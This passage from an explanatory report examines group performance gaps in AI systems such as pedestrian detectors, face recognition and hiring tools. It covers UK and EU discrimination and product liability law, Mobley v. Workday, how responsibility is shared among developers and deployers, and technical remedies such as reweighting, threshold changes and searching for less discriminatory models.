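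### Britain

Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers more settings than the US statutes, including private services and the work of public authorities. Under the Act, an organisation discriminates indirectly when it applies a neutral provision, criterion or practice that puts a protected group, and the claimant, at a particular disadvantage, unless it can show that the measure is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The claimant does not have to prove intent.

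A claimant also does not have to explain why her group is at a disadvantage. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a test for promotion. Minority ethnic candidates passed at about 40% of the white candidates' rate, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that the claimants did not need to show the reason. So a claimant who can show that a face check fails more often for Black people does not have to find out whether the training data or the camera causes the failures. She still has to show that the face check, rather than something else, put her at the disadvantage.

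Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Britain, lost access to the Uber Eats app after its face recognition checks failed to verify him, and brought a race discrimination claim. Uber settled in 2024, so the tribunal never ruled on whether the software discriminated.

The Act does little to protect the child in the street. Its age protection in services and public functions does not apply to people under 18. A court might also decide that the Act's rules on services do not cover a passing pedestrian, whatever their age, because a taxi company provides its service to passengers.

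Public bodies are also bound by the public sector equality duty, which requires them to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The leading case on how it applies to AI is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force's use of live face recognition, which compared faces in Cardiff crowds with a watchlist. The Court of Appeal ruled this use unlawful, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where.

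The court also found a breach of the equality duty. The force had never tried to find out, through its own tests or an independent check, whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier refused to disclose its training data for commercial reasons. The court considered that understandable but held that it did not release the police from their duty. The force also relied on an officer reviewing each match before anyone acted, but the court held that this was not enough. There was no clear evidence that the software was biased, so Bridges won this point without proving a capability gap.

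The duty required South Wales Police to investigate, but it does not specify what a force must do with its findings. The police chiefs who restored the lower threshold for database searches could argue that they had weighed its unequal false matches against the leads lost at a higher threshold, and a court would examine whether they had. The duty does not bind a private insurer. A breach does not entitle anyone to damages, since the remedy is judicial review of the public body's decision.

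### The European Union

EU law defines indirect discrimination much as British law does, but its coverage varies by trait. The rules on race and ethnic origin cover employment, education, social protection, and goods and services, including housing. The equal treatment directives cover age and disability only in employment. If a shop's face recognition system wrongly flags a Black customer, the customer could rely on EU race discrimination law. The EU rules on age would not help a child whom a detector misses. Member states can go further in their own laws.

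The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead obliges developers of "high-risk" systems to look for problems before anyone complains. Their training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. Developers must examine the data for biases that could affect health and safety or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. The system must be appropriately accurate, and its instructions must state how accurate it is, including, where appropriate, for the particular groups on whom the deployer will use it. This last provision comes closest to requiring developers to disclose a capability gap.

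Auditors need sensitive information such as ethnic origin to compare groups, but European privacy law restricts its use. The Act lets developers of high-risk systems process this information where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards such as deleting it afterwards.

The Act's high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and identifying people at a distance by their faces. The list of biometric uses excludes software that only checks whether people are who they claim to be, so a face check at login is not high-risk on that ground. Cars fall under separate vehicle safety legislation, and most of the Act does not apply to them directly. The Commission must consider the Act's requirements when it writes future vehicle rules, so makers of pedestrian detectors could eventually have to use representative data and meet accuracy requirements.

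These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. On that timetable, an insurer screening applicants in Paris in December 2026 could still buy a recogniser whose developer had never compared its errors between groups, although French and EU discrimination law would already apply to the result.

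The AI Act gives people no right to damages for a breach. Someone who suspects a breach can complain to the national authority that supervises the market, and a person subject to certain high-risk decisions can ask the deployer to explain the system's role. A rejected applicant who wants compensation would still have to bring a discrimination claim, and the developer's records of its bias checks could be useful evidence.

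## Who is responsible for a capability gap

Several organisations usually contribute to a capability gap. In the insurer's case, one company trained the speech recogniser, another built it into a hiring tool, and the insurer bought the tool and set the cutoff of 60. Each has an excuse. The recogniser's developer never rejected an applicant, the tool's vendor did not train the recogniser, and the insurer built neither. To judge these excuses, an investigator has to find out what each party could have changed.

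### What each party controls

| Party | What it controls | What it usually does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Those who assemble the data | Whom they film or record, how they label people, and what they disclose about missing groups | Which products other people train on the data |
| Developer | The training data, model, objective and compression, and the tests before release | Where and on whom a customer uses the system |
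| Deployer | Whether to buy the system, where to use it, often its threshold, and what happens when it fails | How the model works internally |
| Regulator | The test a product has to pass, and which groups the test includes | The design of any one product |

A company that builds its own driving software and runs its own taxis is both developer and deployer, so it has no one else to blame for a capability gap.

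A regulator can help create a gap by setting a weak test. For example, a manufacturer that followed the 2013 US guidance on pulse oximeters could easily have missed a large error on dark skin. But US courts generally treat compliance with a safety standard as evidence, but not proof, that a product is safe, so a manufacturer that knew its oximeter read too high on dark skin could not rely on the guidance alone as a defense. A patient would find it very hard to sue the regulator, because US law shields federal agencies from most claims over policy judgments.

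### A procedure for assigning responsibility

An investigator can put four questions to each party:

1. Could it have foreseen the gap?
2. Could it have measured the gap?
3. Could it have reduced the gap, and at what cost?
4. Did it decide to use the system on people?

For the insurer's hiring tool, the answers might be:

| | Recogniser's developer | Hiring tool's vendor | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
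| Foresee | Yes, from audits published since 2020 | Yes, from the same audits | Probably, if it had asked the vendor about errors |
| Measure | Yes for word errors, but not their effect on interviews | Yes, with applicants' race from its customers | Yes, from its recordings and hiring records |
| Reduce | By retraining, which is costly but helps every customer | By switching to another recogniser at the same price | By requesting the switch, or paying $8 per applicant for corrections |
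| Decide to use | No | It chose the recogniser | Yes |

The vendor has the weakest excuse, because it could have reduced the gap at almost no cost. The insurer is also responsible, since it used these scores to reject people. The developer is less responsible if it warned the vendor that it had never tested the recogniser on Black speakers, because the vendor then ignored a known risk. But if the developer advertised equal accuracy for everyone, it bears much of the blame.

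Blaming one party does not automatically reduce the blame on another. The insurer is no less responsible for failing to ask about errors because the vendor also failed to look for them. A party that made itself unable to measure the gap, for instance by signing a contract that forbids testing, should not be held less responsible because of that inability.

### How knowledge changes the case

Two developers can release identical detectors that perform differently on children and adults, yet not be equally responsible for the gap. For example, one may never have compared the two groups, while the other did and released the detector anyway.

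The first developer may be negligent, depending on whether a careful developer would have looked for the gap. Now that the audits have been published, a carmaker can no longer plausibly call an age gap unforeseeable. South Wales Police lost part of the *Bridges* case because it had failed to look for bias.

The second developer has decided to accept the gap, which can be the right decision. If the only available remedy were to retrain the detector on children, and this would double the number of adults hit, the developer would have a good reason to keep the current version. But it has to be able to give that reason, which may no longer hold when a better remedy appears. In many US states, a company that consciously disregards a known danger may have to pay punitive damages on top of compensation.

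Inside a company, the person who knows about a gap may not be the one who approves the release. An engineer might measure the age gap in March, and a manager who has never seen the result might approve the car in June. Courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, so the manager's ignorance would be a poor defence for the company. A signed record of who saw the audit, what alternatives they considered and why they went ahead would show whether anyone made the decision.

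### Whether harm across a fleet escapes responsibility

The legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu argues that ordinary ideas of responsibility do not fit the inequalities that autonomous vehicles may produce. Liu starts from the philosopher H. L. A. Hart's four senses of responsibility. Causal responsibility means bringing something about. Role responsibility means having the duties of a position. Capacity responsibility means being able to understand and follow rules, and liability responsibility means being legally answerable.

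A human driver who hits someone can be responsible in all four senses. When a driverless car hits someone, the car is the immediate cause, but it can't answer for what it did. The programmers and the manufacturer have duties, but the collision may happen even if they fulfil them. Passengers are poor substitutes for a driver, since people in simulator experiments cited by Liu needed up to 40 seconds to regain awareness of the road.

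Liu's main concern is a second gap in responsibility, which appears only across a fleet. Because every car follows the same preferences, a small bias in them repeatedly falls on the same kind of person. The manufacturer can defend each decision individually and say it meant to reduce total harm. If nobody intended the pattern and no law recognises it as a wrong, the people who bear the extra risk are harmed but have no legal complaint. Liu proposes a duty based on risk, under which those who benefit from the cars, including passengers and manufacturers, would have to justify any extra danger they impose on others.

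Liu was writing mainly about preferences in unavoidable crashes, but the argument applies at least as well to detection errors, which are even less likely to be intended. The argument is largely correct about current US law, which gives pedestrians no general legal claim over unequal risk.

It is less convincing about responsibility. Someone approves each version of the software for the whole fleet, and that person can be responsible for the pattern even if no single collision reveals it. A developer's duties can also include checking how well the software works for each group before release. A developer that skipped this check could not then say that everyone had done their job.

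Liu also suggests that independent human decisions are less likely to disadvantage the same groups systematically. In the Portland crossing experiment, however, drivers with no common policy still made Black men wait longer. A fleet's shared software makes such a pattern easier to find, because an auditor can test one detector instead of thousands of drivers.

### Suing after a missed detection

An injured pedestrian in the United States can sue for negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

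B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. In the earlier fleet example, driving more slowly near schools would prevent three collisions with children per million encounters. If the average loss were $2 million, the precaution would prevent $6 million of harm. A company that refused to slow its cars down would be negligent by this formula if the longer journeys cost $1 million, but not if they cost $10 million.

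The formula applies to each precaution separately, so a company that improved night braking for adults could still be negligent for omitting a cheap measure that protects children. But the formula gives no extra weight to people already at high risk. Preventing three collisions among children counts the same as preventing three among adults, if the losses are equal. They may not be, because compensation often includes lost earnings, and harm to a group with low earnings then counts for less.

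The pedestrian can also claim that the car's design was defective. In many states, the pedestrian must show that there was a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practical change that would have reduced a foreseeable risk without excessive cost or loss of usefulness. Courts in other states consider whether the car was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A pedestrian wearing reflective strips who was hit by a car that failed the IIHS tests could point to the Subaru Forester, which avoided a dummy dressed the same way. That would be strong evidence that a practical alternative existed. The manufacturer could reply that the Forester's system had other drawbacks, or that the human driver should have braked.

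The family of an injured child would have more difficulty. Showing that some research detectors find far more children in photographs than others would not establish that any of them would have prevented the crash. A better test is to run an alternative detector on the images the car recorded. Suppose the car was travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, needed about 21 metres to stop, and first detected the child at 15 metres. An alternative that detected the child at 30 metres would probably have prevented the collision.

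A gap between children and adults helps the family mainly as evidence that the developer could have foreseen the danger.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to write a new product liability directive into national law. It covers products placed on the market after that date, while older ones remain under the 1985 directive. Under both, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

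The new directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for defects introduced by updates under its control, so a carmaker could be liable for an update that made a detector miss more children, even if the car was originally safe. Developers of defective components can also be liable, which could include the detector's supplier.

The directive also lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A court can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

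Under EU law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Carmakers can foresee that children will walk near roads, so they could hardly argue that people aren't entitled to expect their cars to detect children. They could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, though member states may restrict this defence. The published audits would make it difficult to use this defence if the defect were that the cars detect children less reliably than adults.

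The directive compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination alone.

### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading US case on whether a vendor is responsible for a hiring tool that employers use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours (BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that the tools learn from employers' existing workforces and reproduce their biases, which Workday denies. The alleged bias resembles a learned preference more than a recogniser's mistakes, but the rulings on who is responsible could apply to both.

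**The vendor as agent.** In January 2024, the court dismissed Mobley's first attempt, which described Workday as an employment agency (Proskauer's *Job Applicant’s Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*). In July, Lin allowed a different theory, under which a vendor can itself be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting candidates or advancing them to an interview (Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024)).

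The ruling depended on a distinction quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*. On the facts alleged, Workday's software took part in the hiring decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than applying employers' criteria "in a rote way". By this reasoning, the vendor that scores the insurer's applicants could be an agent. The company that only supplies the speech recogniser has a better defence, because transcription is not a traditional hiring function.

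Before the March 2026 ruling on age claims, Workday argued that Congress had considered an amendment to cover job applicants but did not pass it. In that ruling, Judge Lin dismissed the California claims and the disability claim of a plaintiff with cancer and asthma, but let the plaintiffs refile them, according to Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

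The plaintiffs added detail, and on 22 June Lin let the California claims and the disability claim proceed. Workday had argued that its liability under California law depended on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin disagreed, relying on a 2023 decision by the state's supreme court. Under that decision, an agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities, so a vendor could be responsible even if its customer is not. Lin removed a new claim about Asian American applicants and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for using the tools on its own applicants, because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add them.

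No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and in September the plaintiffs asked to bring their other claims as a class action. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked Judge Lin to break up the group bringing the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's arguments. Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge", and says that each customer configures the features and decides whom to reject. It also argues that applicants reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

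That comparison is directly relevant to causation, but identical outcomes for the people who joined a lawsuit are weak evidence of rejection rates among all applicants. A stronger test would compare rejection rates by group before and after each employer switched on the feature. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### What the plaintiffs may see

In May 2026, magistrate judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday could keep its bias tests confidential, including their data, code and results. Attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, normally protects communications but not facts. But Workday's lawyers had selected the test data to give legal advice, and Beeler accepted that disclosing it could reveal their thinking, as Favro explains in *AI Governance*. Lin let the ruling stand in June.

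Workday did not claim privilege over the raw applicant data, according to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*. But Beeler also held that Workday did not have to produce it, because its contracts give it no right to obtain customers' data on demand. The plaintiffs therefore have to ask the employers, some of which had told them to ask Workday, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*.

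The consequences were visible by November, when Workday argued that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age at all. According to Bot Mutiny, this was because the data the plaintiffs had obtained did not include ages. An employer that wants to be able to investigate complaints should therefore secure access to its applicants' scores, and the right to test them, before signing a contract with a vendor.

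Beeler ordered Workday to produce the workforce statistics it files with federal agencies. Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring, so the statistics could show whether it knew of possible disparities.

### Whether liability discourages testing

An audit can create the best evidence against the company that commissioned it. A company that expects a lawsuit might therefore prefer not to look. Let g be the chance that a gap exists, T the cost of testing, F the cost of fixing a gap, and L the expected liability for a gap that the company never measured. Testing and fixing any gap is cheaper than not testing if

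T + g × F < g × L

Suppose a company faces a 40% chance of a gap, a test costs $50,000, and liability for an unmeasured gap is $500,000. Not testing costs $200,000 on average. If a fix costs $100,000, testing and fixing any gap costs $90,000 on average, so the company should test. If a fix costs $600,000, testing and fixing costs $290,000 on average, so not testing is cheaper. Testing and then leaving a gap in place could be the most expensive choice, costing $650,000 on average if punitive damages raised the liability for a known gap to $1.5 million.

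The worry is therefore justified mainly where gaps are expensive to fix. A law can change the calculation by making it more expensive not to test. In the example, if failing to test raised the liability for a gap to $800,000, not testing would cost $320,000 and even the expensive fix would be worthwhile.

Under California's rules for hiring tools, a lack of testing can count against an employer. Agencies may also consider the quality and scope of a test, its results and what the employer did about them, so a superficial audit should count for little. Connecticut's new law lets a court consider evidence of testing or "similar proactive efforts", according to Epstein Becker Green. Neither state guarantees that a company that tests will win its case, which is sensible because a guarantee would protect a company that found a gap and ignored it.

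Legal privilege makes testing safer for a company, because claimants may never see the results, but it also removes some of the pressure to fix the problems that testing reveals. But a company that wants credit for its tests has to disclose them. Houston Harbaugh warn that using favourable results as a defence puts the privilege at risk, and advise companies to keep tests for legal advice separate from tests for regulators.

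That is sound legal advice, but it could let a company find a gap in a confidential test and then show a court a narrower test that it passed. Workday says it tests its products rigorously "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups" (Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026)), but outsiders can check little of this because the results are confidential. Beeler held that mentioning the tests in public did not waive the privilege, because Workday had not relied on them in court.

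An organisation can't choose to stay ignorant of a capability gap if the law requires it to test for one. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. But the required comparisons cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so an employer could comply without learning that its speech recogniser fails applicants with aphasia.

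## Ways to reduce a gap and what each costs

The cheapest remedy depends on which stage causes the gap, so a developer should look for the cause before spending money. The remedies below range from changing the training data to taking the system out of use. Some help every group and cost only money, while others make one group safer but leave another worse off.

### More data on the people the system misses

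A developer whose detector misses children can add pictures of children to the training data. This means paying for filming and labelling, but accuracy for adults usually drops little if the developer keeps the old images. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) reports that training a model on a more balanced set of faces raised the share of women aged 60 to 69 whom it correctly classified as female from 57.9% to 63.2%, with a small drop in overall accuracy.

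Each further improvement tends to need more images than the last. In the earlier example, the miss rate for children fell from 34% to 29% and then to 26% as the number of images doubled twice. If the developer went from 1,000 images to 4,000, the same pattern suggests that the next 4,000 would lower the miss rate by only about 2 points. More data may not help some groups at all, so it is worth plotting the miss rate against the number of images before paying for a large collection.

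There is very little data on some groups. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026), a project on traffic signals that adapt to vulnerable pedestrians, needed pictures of elderly people, wheelchair users and children. Three common pedestrian datasets did not label these groups, and the researchers knew of only one public dataset that did. Liu and colleagues staged their pictures of mobility aids with volunteers. Filming disabled people in the street would be more realistic, but it would reduce their privacy.

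A cheaper step is random augmentation, which slightly distorts the training images the developer already has, for instance by rotating or darkening them. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared it with other methods on seven image datasets, six of people or their skin and one of birds. Augmentation improved average performance on all seven. The worse-served group gained on six and stayed level on the other, but the gap narrowed on only two because the better-served group often gained more. This is still a good result for a developer who wants fewer errors, but in an audit that measured only gaps, augmentation would fail on the other five datasets.

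### Training for the worst-served group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a small group has little influence. The alternative is to minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest. If s_g is group g's share of the training data and L_g its average loss, the two objectives are:

average loss: minimise the sum over all groups of s_g × L_g

worst-group loss: minimise the largest L_g

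Suppose detector A misses 5% of adults and 26% of children, while detector B misses 7% and 15%. If 3% of the people are children, A misses 5.63% of everyone and B misses 7.24%. A is therefore better for minimising the overall miss rate, but B is better for minimising the highest miss rate in any group, which falls from 26% to 15%. Among 100,000 people, B would miss 330 fewer children but 1,940 more adults than A.

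Reweighting is a compromise in which the developer multiplies one group's errors by a chosen number during training. Here, B becomes the better choice only if a missed child counts about six times as much as a missed adult, and whoever sets the weight has to defend that ratio.

The trade-off can be much better than this. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained models to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities. The smallest group, blond men, made up 1,387 of 162,770 training images. Ordinary training gave 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% for the worst-served group. Training to reduce error in the worst-served group, stopped early, gave 91.8% on average and 88.3% for the worst-served group.

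Stopping training early mattered because a large network can learn to classify all its training images correctly, and after that, giving one group's errors more weight changes almost nothing. Without early stopping or a similar restraint, worst-group training left the worst-served group at 41.1% accuracy.

The standard method can also give extra weight to the wrong group. *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) tested it on speech recognition in several languages. Longer recordings produce higher losses even when the transcript is good, so training gave extra weight to Spanish, which the system already recognised well. The method made recognition worse for the worst-served language in 7 of 14 settings and raised the average error in all 14.

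Bartelds and colleagues then compared recordings of similar total length and limited how much weight any one language could gain. This version improved on ordinary training for the worst-served language in every setting. In the best case, the share of Cantonese characters the model got wrong fell from 97.2% to 51.4%, but the transcripts would still be of little use to a Cantonese speaker.

### When a gap closes because people are worse off

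If a detector misses 15% of children and 5% of adults, an engineer could easily close the gap by making it ignore some adults at random until it missed 15% of them too, but this would make no child safer. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and argue that it follows from measuring fairness only by the difference between groups.

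Training can narrow a gap by making a model less accurate for both groups, though few developers would do this deliberately. In one of the tests by Tan and colleagues, models judged people's ethnicity from their faces. Worst-group training narrowed the accuracy gap between men and women from 0.87 to 0.60 percentage points, but accuracy fell from 67.2% to 65.8% for the better-served sex and from 66.3% to 65.2% for the other. On five of the seven datasets, this method left both groups worse off than carefully tuned ordinary training did.

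Detector B is different because the extra risk to adults comes with a gain for children. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) reports similar trade-offs among models using tables of data. All eight methods it examined tended to raise selection rates for the disadvantaged group and lower them for the other. Some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable when an employer has a fixed number of interviews to offer. But a car isn't limited to detecting a fixed number of pedestrians, so a developer should first look for a change that helps children without harming adults.

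Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of demanding equal rates. If a detector had to find at least 92% of adults and 92% of children, missing more adults would never help it pass. Someone still has to choose the minimum, and a detector that found 92% of children and 99% of adults would pass despite the seven-point gap.

### Adding a sensor

Retraining a detector cannot recover information that its camera never recorded. The camera-based detectors in *Bias Behind the Wheel* missed both adults and children more often at night. A sensor that works without daylight could help both groups, but the study did not test one.

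The new sensor helps much less if it fails in the same situations as the camera, for instance when a parked van blocks both. The company or its passengers pay for the equipment. A $3,000 sensor on a taxi that drives 300,000 kilometres adds one cent per kilometre, not counting the cost of new training data. Cars already on the road gain nothing unless the company refits them.

### Lowering the threshold for everyone

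Lowering the decision threshold needs no new data or equipment. Suppose a developer tests a car on 10,000 difficult crossings, 1,000 by children and 9,000 by adults. A miss means the car did not detect the person in time to stop.

| | Present threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Children missed | 150 (15%) | 80 (8%) |
| Adults missed | 450 (5%) | 270 (3%) |
| False stops | 500 | 1,500 |

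With the lower threshold, the car detects 70 more children and 180 more adults, and the gap falls from 10 points to 5. The change also triples false braking, adding 1,000 false stops, or four for each extra person detected. Pedestrians of both ages benefit, but the car's passengers and the drivers behind it bear the burden of the false stops.

The designer must now decide how many false stops are as bad as one missed person. If the number is more than four, the designer should lower the threshold. Leaving it unchanged implies that the number is four or fewer, and accepts 250 avoidable misses to prevent 1,000 false stops. Before the test, the designer could have set the threshold without knowing how it affected children and adults. After seeing the table, anyone who approves either threshold is explicitly choosing how to distribute risk between them, even though the software contains no rule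 about age.

Whether to lower the threshold can depend on the place. Outside a school where half the people crossing are children, a car using the lower threshold would detect 450 more people in 10,000 crossings, or one for every 2.2 false stops if the number of false stops stayed the same. In a business district where 1% are children, it would detect 205 more, or one for every 4.9 false stops. A designer willing to accept up to three false stops per additional person detected would lower the threshold only near the school. The car would use the lower threshold for everyone there, so it would not need to guess anyone's age.

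Four is also an average, so a smaller reduction might find most of the extra people with far fewer false stops. The designer should test several thresholds in between. British police chiefs faced a similar choice in reverse, when a higher threshold reduced biased false matches but gave them fewer leads.

### Separate thresholds for different groups

A developer could instead keep the threshold at 0.5 for adults and lower it to 0.3 for children. This would target the cases where the car misses a child and add fewer false stops, but the car would have to classify a faint mark as a child before it had determined whether the mark was a person. Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025) note in *OxEnsemble* that images do not come with group labels, and that setting reliable thresholds for each group takes a large, separate set of test data. Such data is hardest to collect for small groups.

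Face recognition or hiring software could ask people which group they belong to or try to infer it. Two people with the same score could then get different results because of their race or sex, which US law may treat as disparate treatment. Title VII expressly bans different cutoff scores by race, and under *Ricci*, fear of a disparate impact claim does not by itself justify a decision based on race. The legal objection is weaker for a car that brakes sooner for children, since most US discrimination laws do not cover that case.

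Wider data collection usually avoids this problem. A speech recogniser trained on more Black speakers still applies the same rule to every applicant, and its developer can justify the change by its accuracy. Worst-group training is less clear-cut, because it requires a group label for each training example, though not for the people the finished system assesses.

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how lenders test for discrimination. At many US lenders, the people who build a model cannot see group data. A separate team tests the model and may tell the builders to change it without saying what was wrong. One institution limited how often builders could run an automatic bias check, because repeated runs might indirectly reveal the group data.

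These precautions lower the perceived risk of a disparate treatment claim but make gaps slower and harder to fix. Borrowers from the disadvantaged group bear much of the resulting harm. Rystrøm and colleagues developed an alternative for medical images in which several models predict both the disease and the patient's group, then combine the two predictions so that each group meets a minimum detection rate. The hospital doesn't have to enter the patient's group, but the models infer it from the image, so this method might not remove the legal concern.

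### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A developer can also train many models and choose among those that are about equally accurate. Models with the same overall accuracy can make different mistakes, because training depends partly on chance, such as the order of the examples. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that, with some effort, a firm can almost certainly find a model less discriminatory than the one it started with.

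Most of the lenders that Black and colleagues describe search for a fairer model by removing one input at a time and retraining. That method suits a loan model with a list of inputs, but not a model that analyzes photographs. A few lenders build thousands of candidate models with different designs and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1% to 2% of the best. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which uses mortgage lending as its example, recommends comparing different types of model as well as versions of one type.

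In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) retrained a model on random samples of the same data, chose the version with the smallest difference in selection rates between groups, and checked it on new data. On an income dataset, searching up to 100 versions of one type of model reduced the difference by about 1 percentage point and slightly improved the model's predictions. On a smaller credit dataset, where the initial difference was tiny, none of the searches reduced it significantly.

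A firm also has to decide when to stop. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose continuing until

b × expected reduction from one more model ≤ c

where c is the cost of training the model and b the value of reducing the disparity by one unit. If training costs $500 and the firm values a 1-point reduction at $50,000, it should stop when another model would be expected to gain no more than 0.01 points. In tests on credit and housing data, gains fell to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models. The rule requires the firm to put a price on the disparity, much as the designer of the car had to price false stops.

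A long search can also find a model that only looks better by luck. Laufer and colleagues point out that a rule that memorised who to select could be perfectly accurate on one dataset and show no disparity on another, yet be useless for new applicants. In the income experiment described above, the chosen model was the least discriminatory candidate on new data in only about 37% of searches. An honest firm will therefore sometimes reject a model that would have done better. Finding the best model can take an impractical amount of computing, but Laufer and colleagues proved that a firm with full information about the population can efficiently get close to it.

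There is no settled answer to how much accuracy a firm should give up to reduce a disparity. Courts and regulators have variously described the alternative as "equally effective", "approximately equally effective" or serving the same purpose, according to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025). Inside lenders, business managers usually decide how much loss to accept. One interviewee told Black and colleagues that modellers objected to losing a millionth of a point on a standard accuracy measure. Another asked why a lender that let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it would not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. This objection is strong because the lender has already shown it can do business with a less accurate model.

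Outsiders have fewer options. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) notes that the straightforward methods require the trained model or much of its training data, which a rejected applicant rarely has. Searching through alternative models also cannot restore missing information. If a speech recogniser has turned "hurt" into "here", training 1,000 versions of the scoring model will not recover what the applicant said.

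### Slowing down, handing over and withdrawing

If the system cannot improve soon, the deployer can change how it is used. Slowing from 60 to 50 kilometres an hour let the car in the earlier example stop for a child as well as an adult. Over 500 metres near a school, this adds six seconds to a journey. With 100,000 such journeys a day, passengers would lose about 167 hours in total, but each would lose little.

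Suspending the service at night would avoid the conditions in which *Bias Behind the Wheel* found the most misses for both adults and children. But the age gap was almost as large by day, so the restriction would reduce exposure to a weak detector without making detection more equal between the two groups. People who travel at night would also lose the service. If they switched to human drivers who hit more pedestrians than the driverless cars do, the restriction could cause more injuries than it prevented.

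Handing difficult cases to a person works best when there is time. The insurer could have people correct only the transcripts with low confidence scores from the recogniser. If a quarter of the 1,400 applicants had such transcripts, the cost at $8 per applicant would fall from $11,200 to $2,800. But wrong transcripts can also get high confidence scores, and if that happens more often with Black applicants, the insurer will miss many of the worst transcripts. It should also check a random sample from each group. Applicants whose speech the recogniser handles badly may also wait longer for a decision.

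A self-driving car often has less than a second to react, so it cannot wait for a remote operator to identify a child. Human review can fail even without time pressure. British police inspectors found that some officers relied too heavily on face recognition matches they were supposed to check.

Withdrawing a system is justified when a group faces more risk with it than with whatever would replace it, if anything, and no other remedy can correct this soon. In the earlier fleet example, the car hit five children where human drivers would have hit ten, so withdrawing it would have put more children in danger. A shop that stops using face recognition to spot suspected thieves might lose more stock, but it would no longer subject innocent customers to false matches.

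### Testing again and watching for the gap to return

The developer should test the repaired system on people who played no part in choosing the remedy, using the same overlap rule and the threshold the system will use. The test has to cover every group, not only the one the developer set out to help. In one experiment by Bartelds and colleagues, the error rate for Korean fell from 34.2% to 27.6% while the rate for Khmer stayed at 31.3%, so Khmer became the language with the highest error rate. The developer should also repeat the test after compression and count false alarms as well as misses.

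A detector that just meets a minimum rate in one test may fall below it in the next. Rystrøm and colleagues give a formula for the safety margin:

p_min = k + z × √(k(1 − k)(1/m + 1/n))

Here k is the minimum detection rate on new data, m is the number of people in the first test, n is the number in the later one, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. For 95% confidence that the detector will find at least 90% of 600 new children, it must find about 94% of the 200 children in the first test. The car with the lower threshold found only 92%. With 2,000 children in each test, about 91.6% would be enough.

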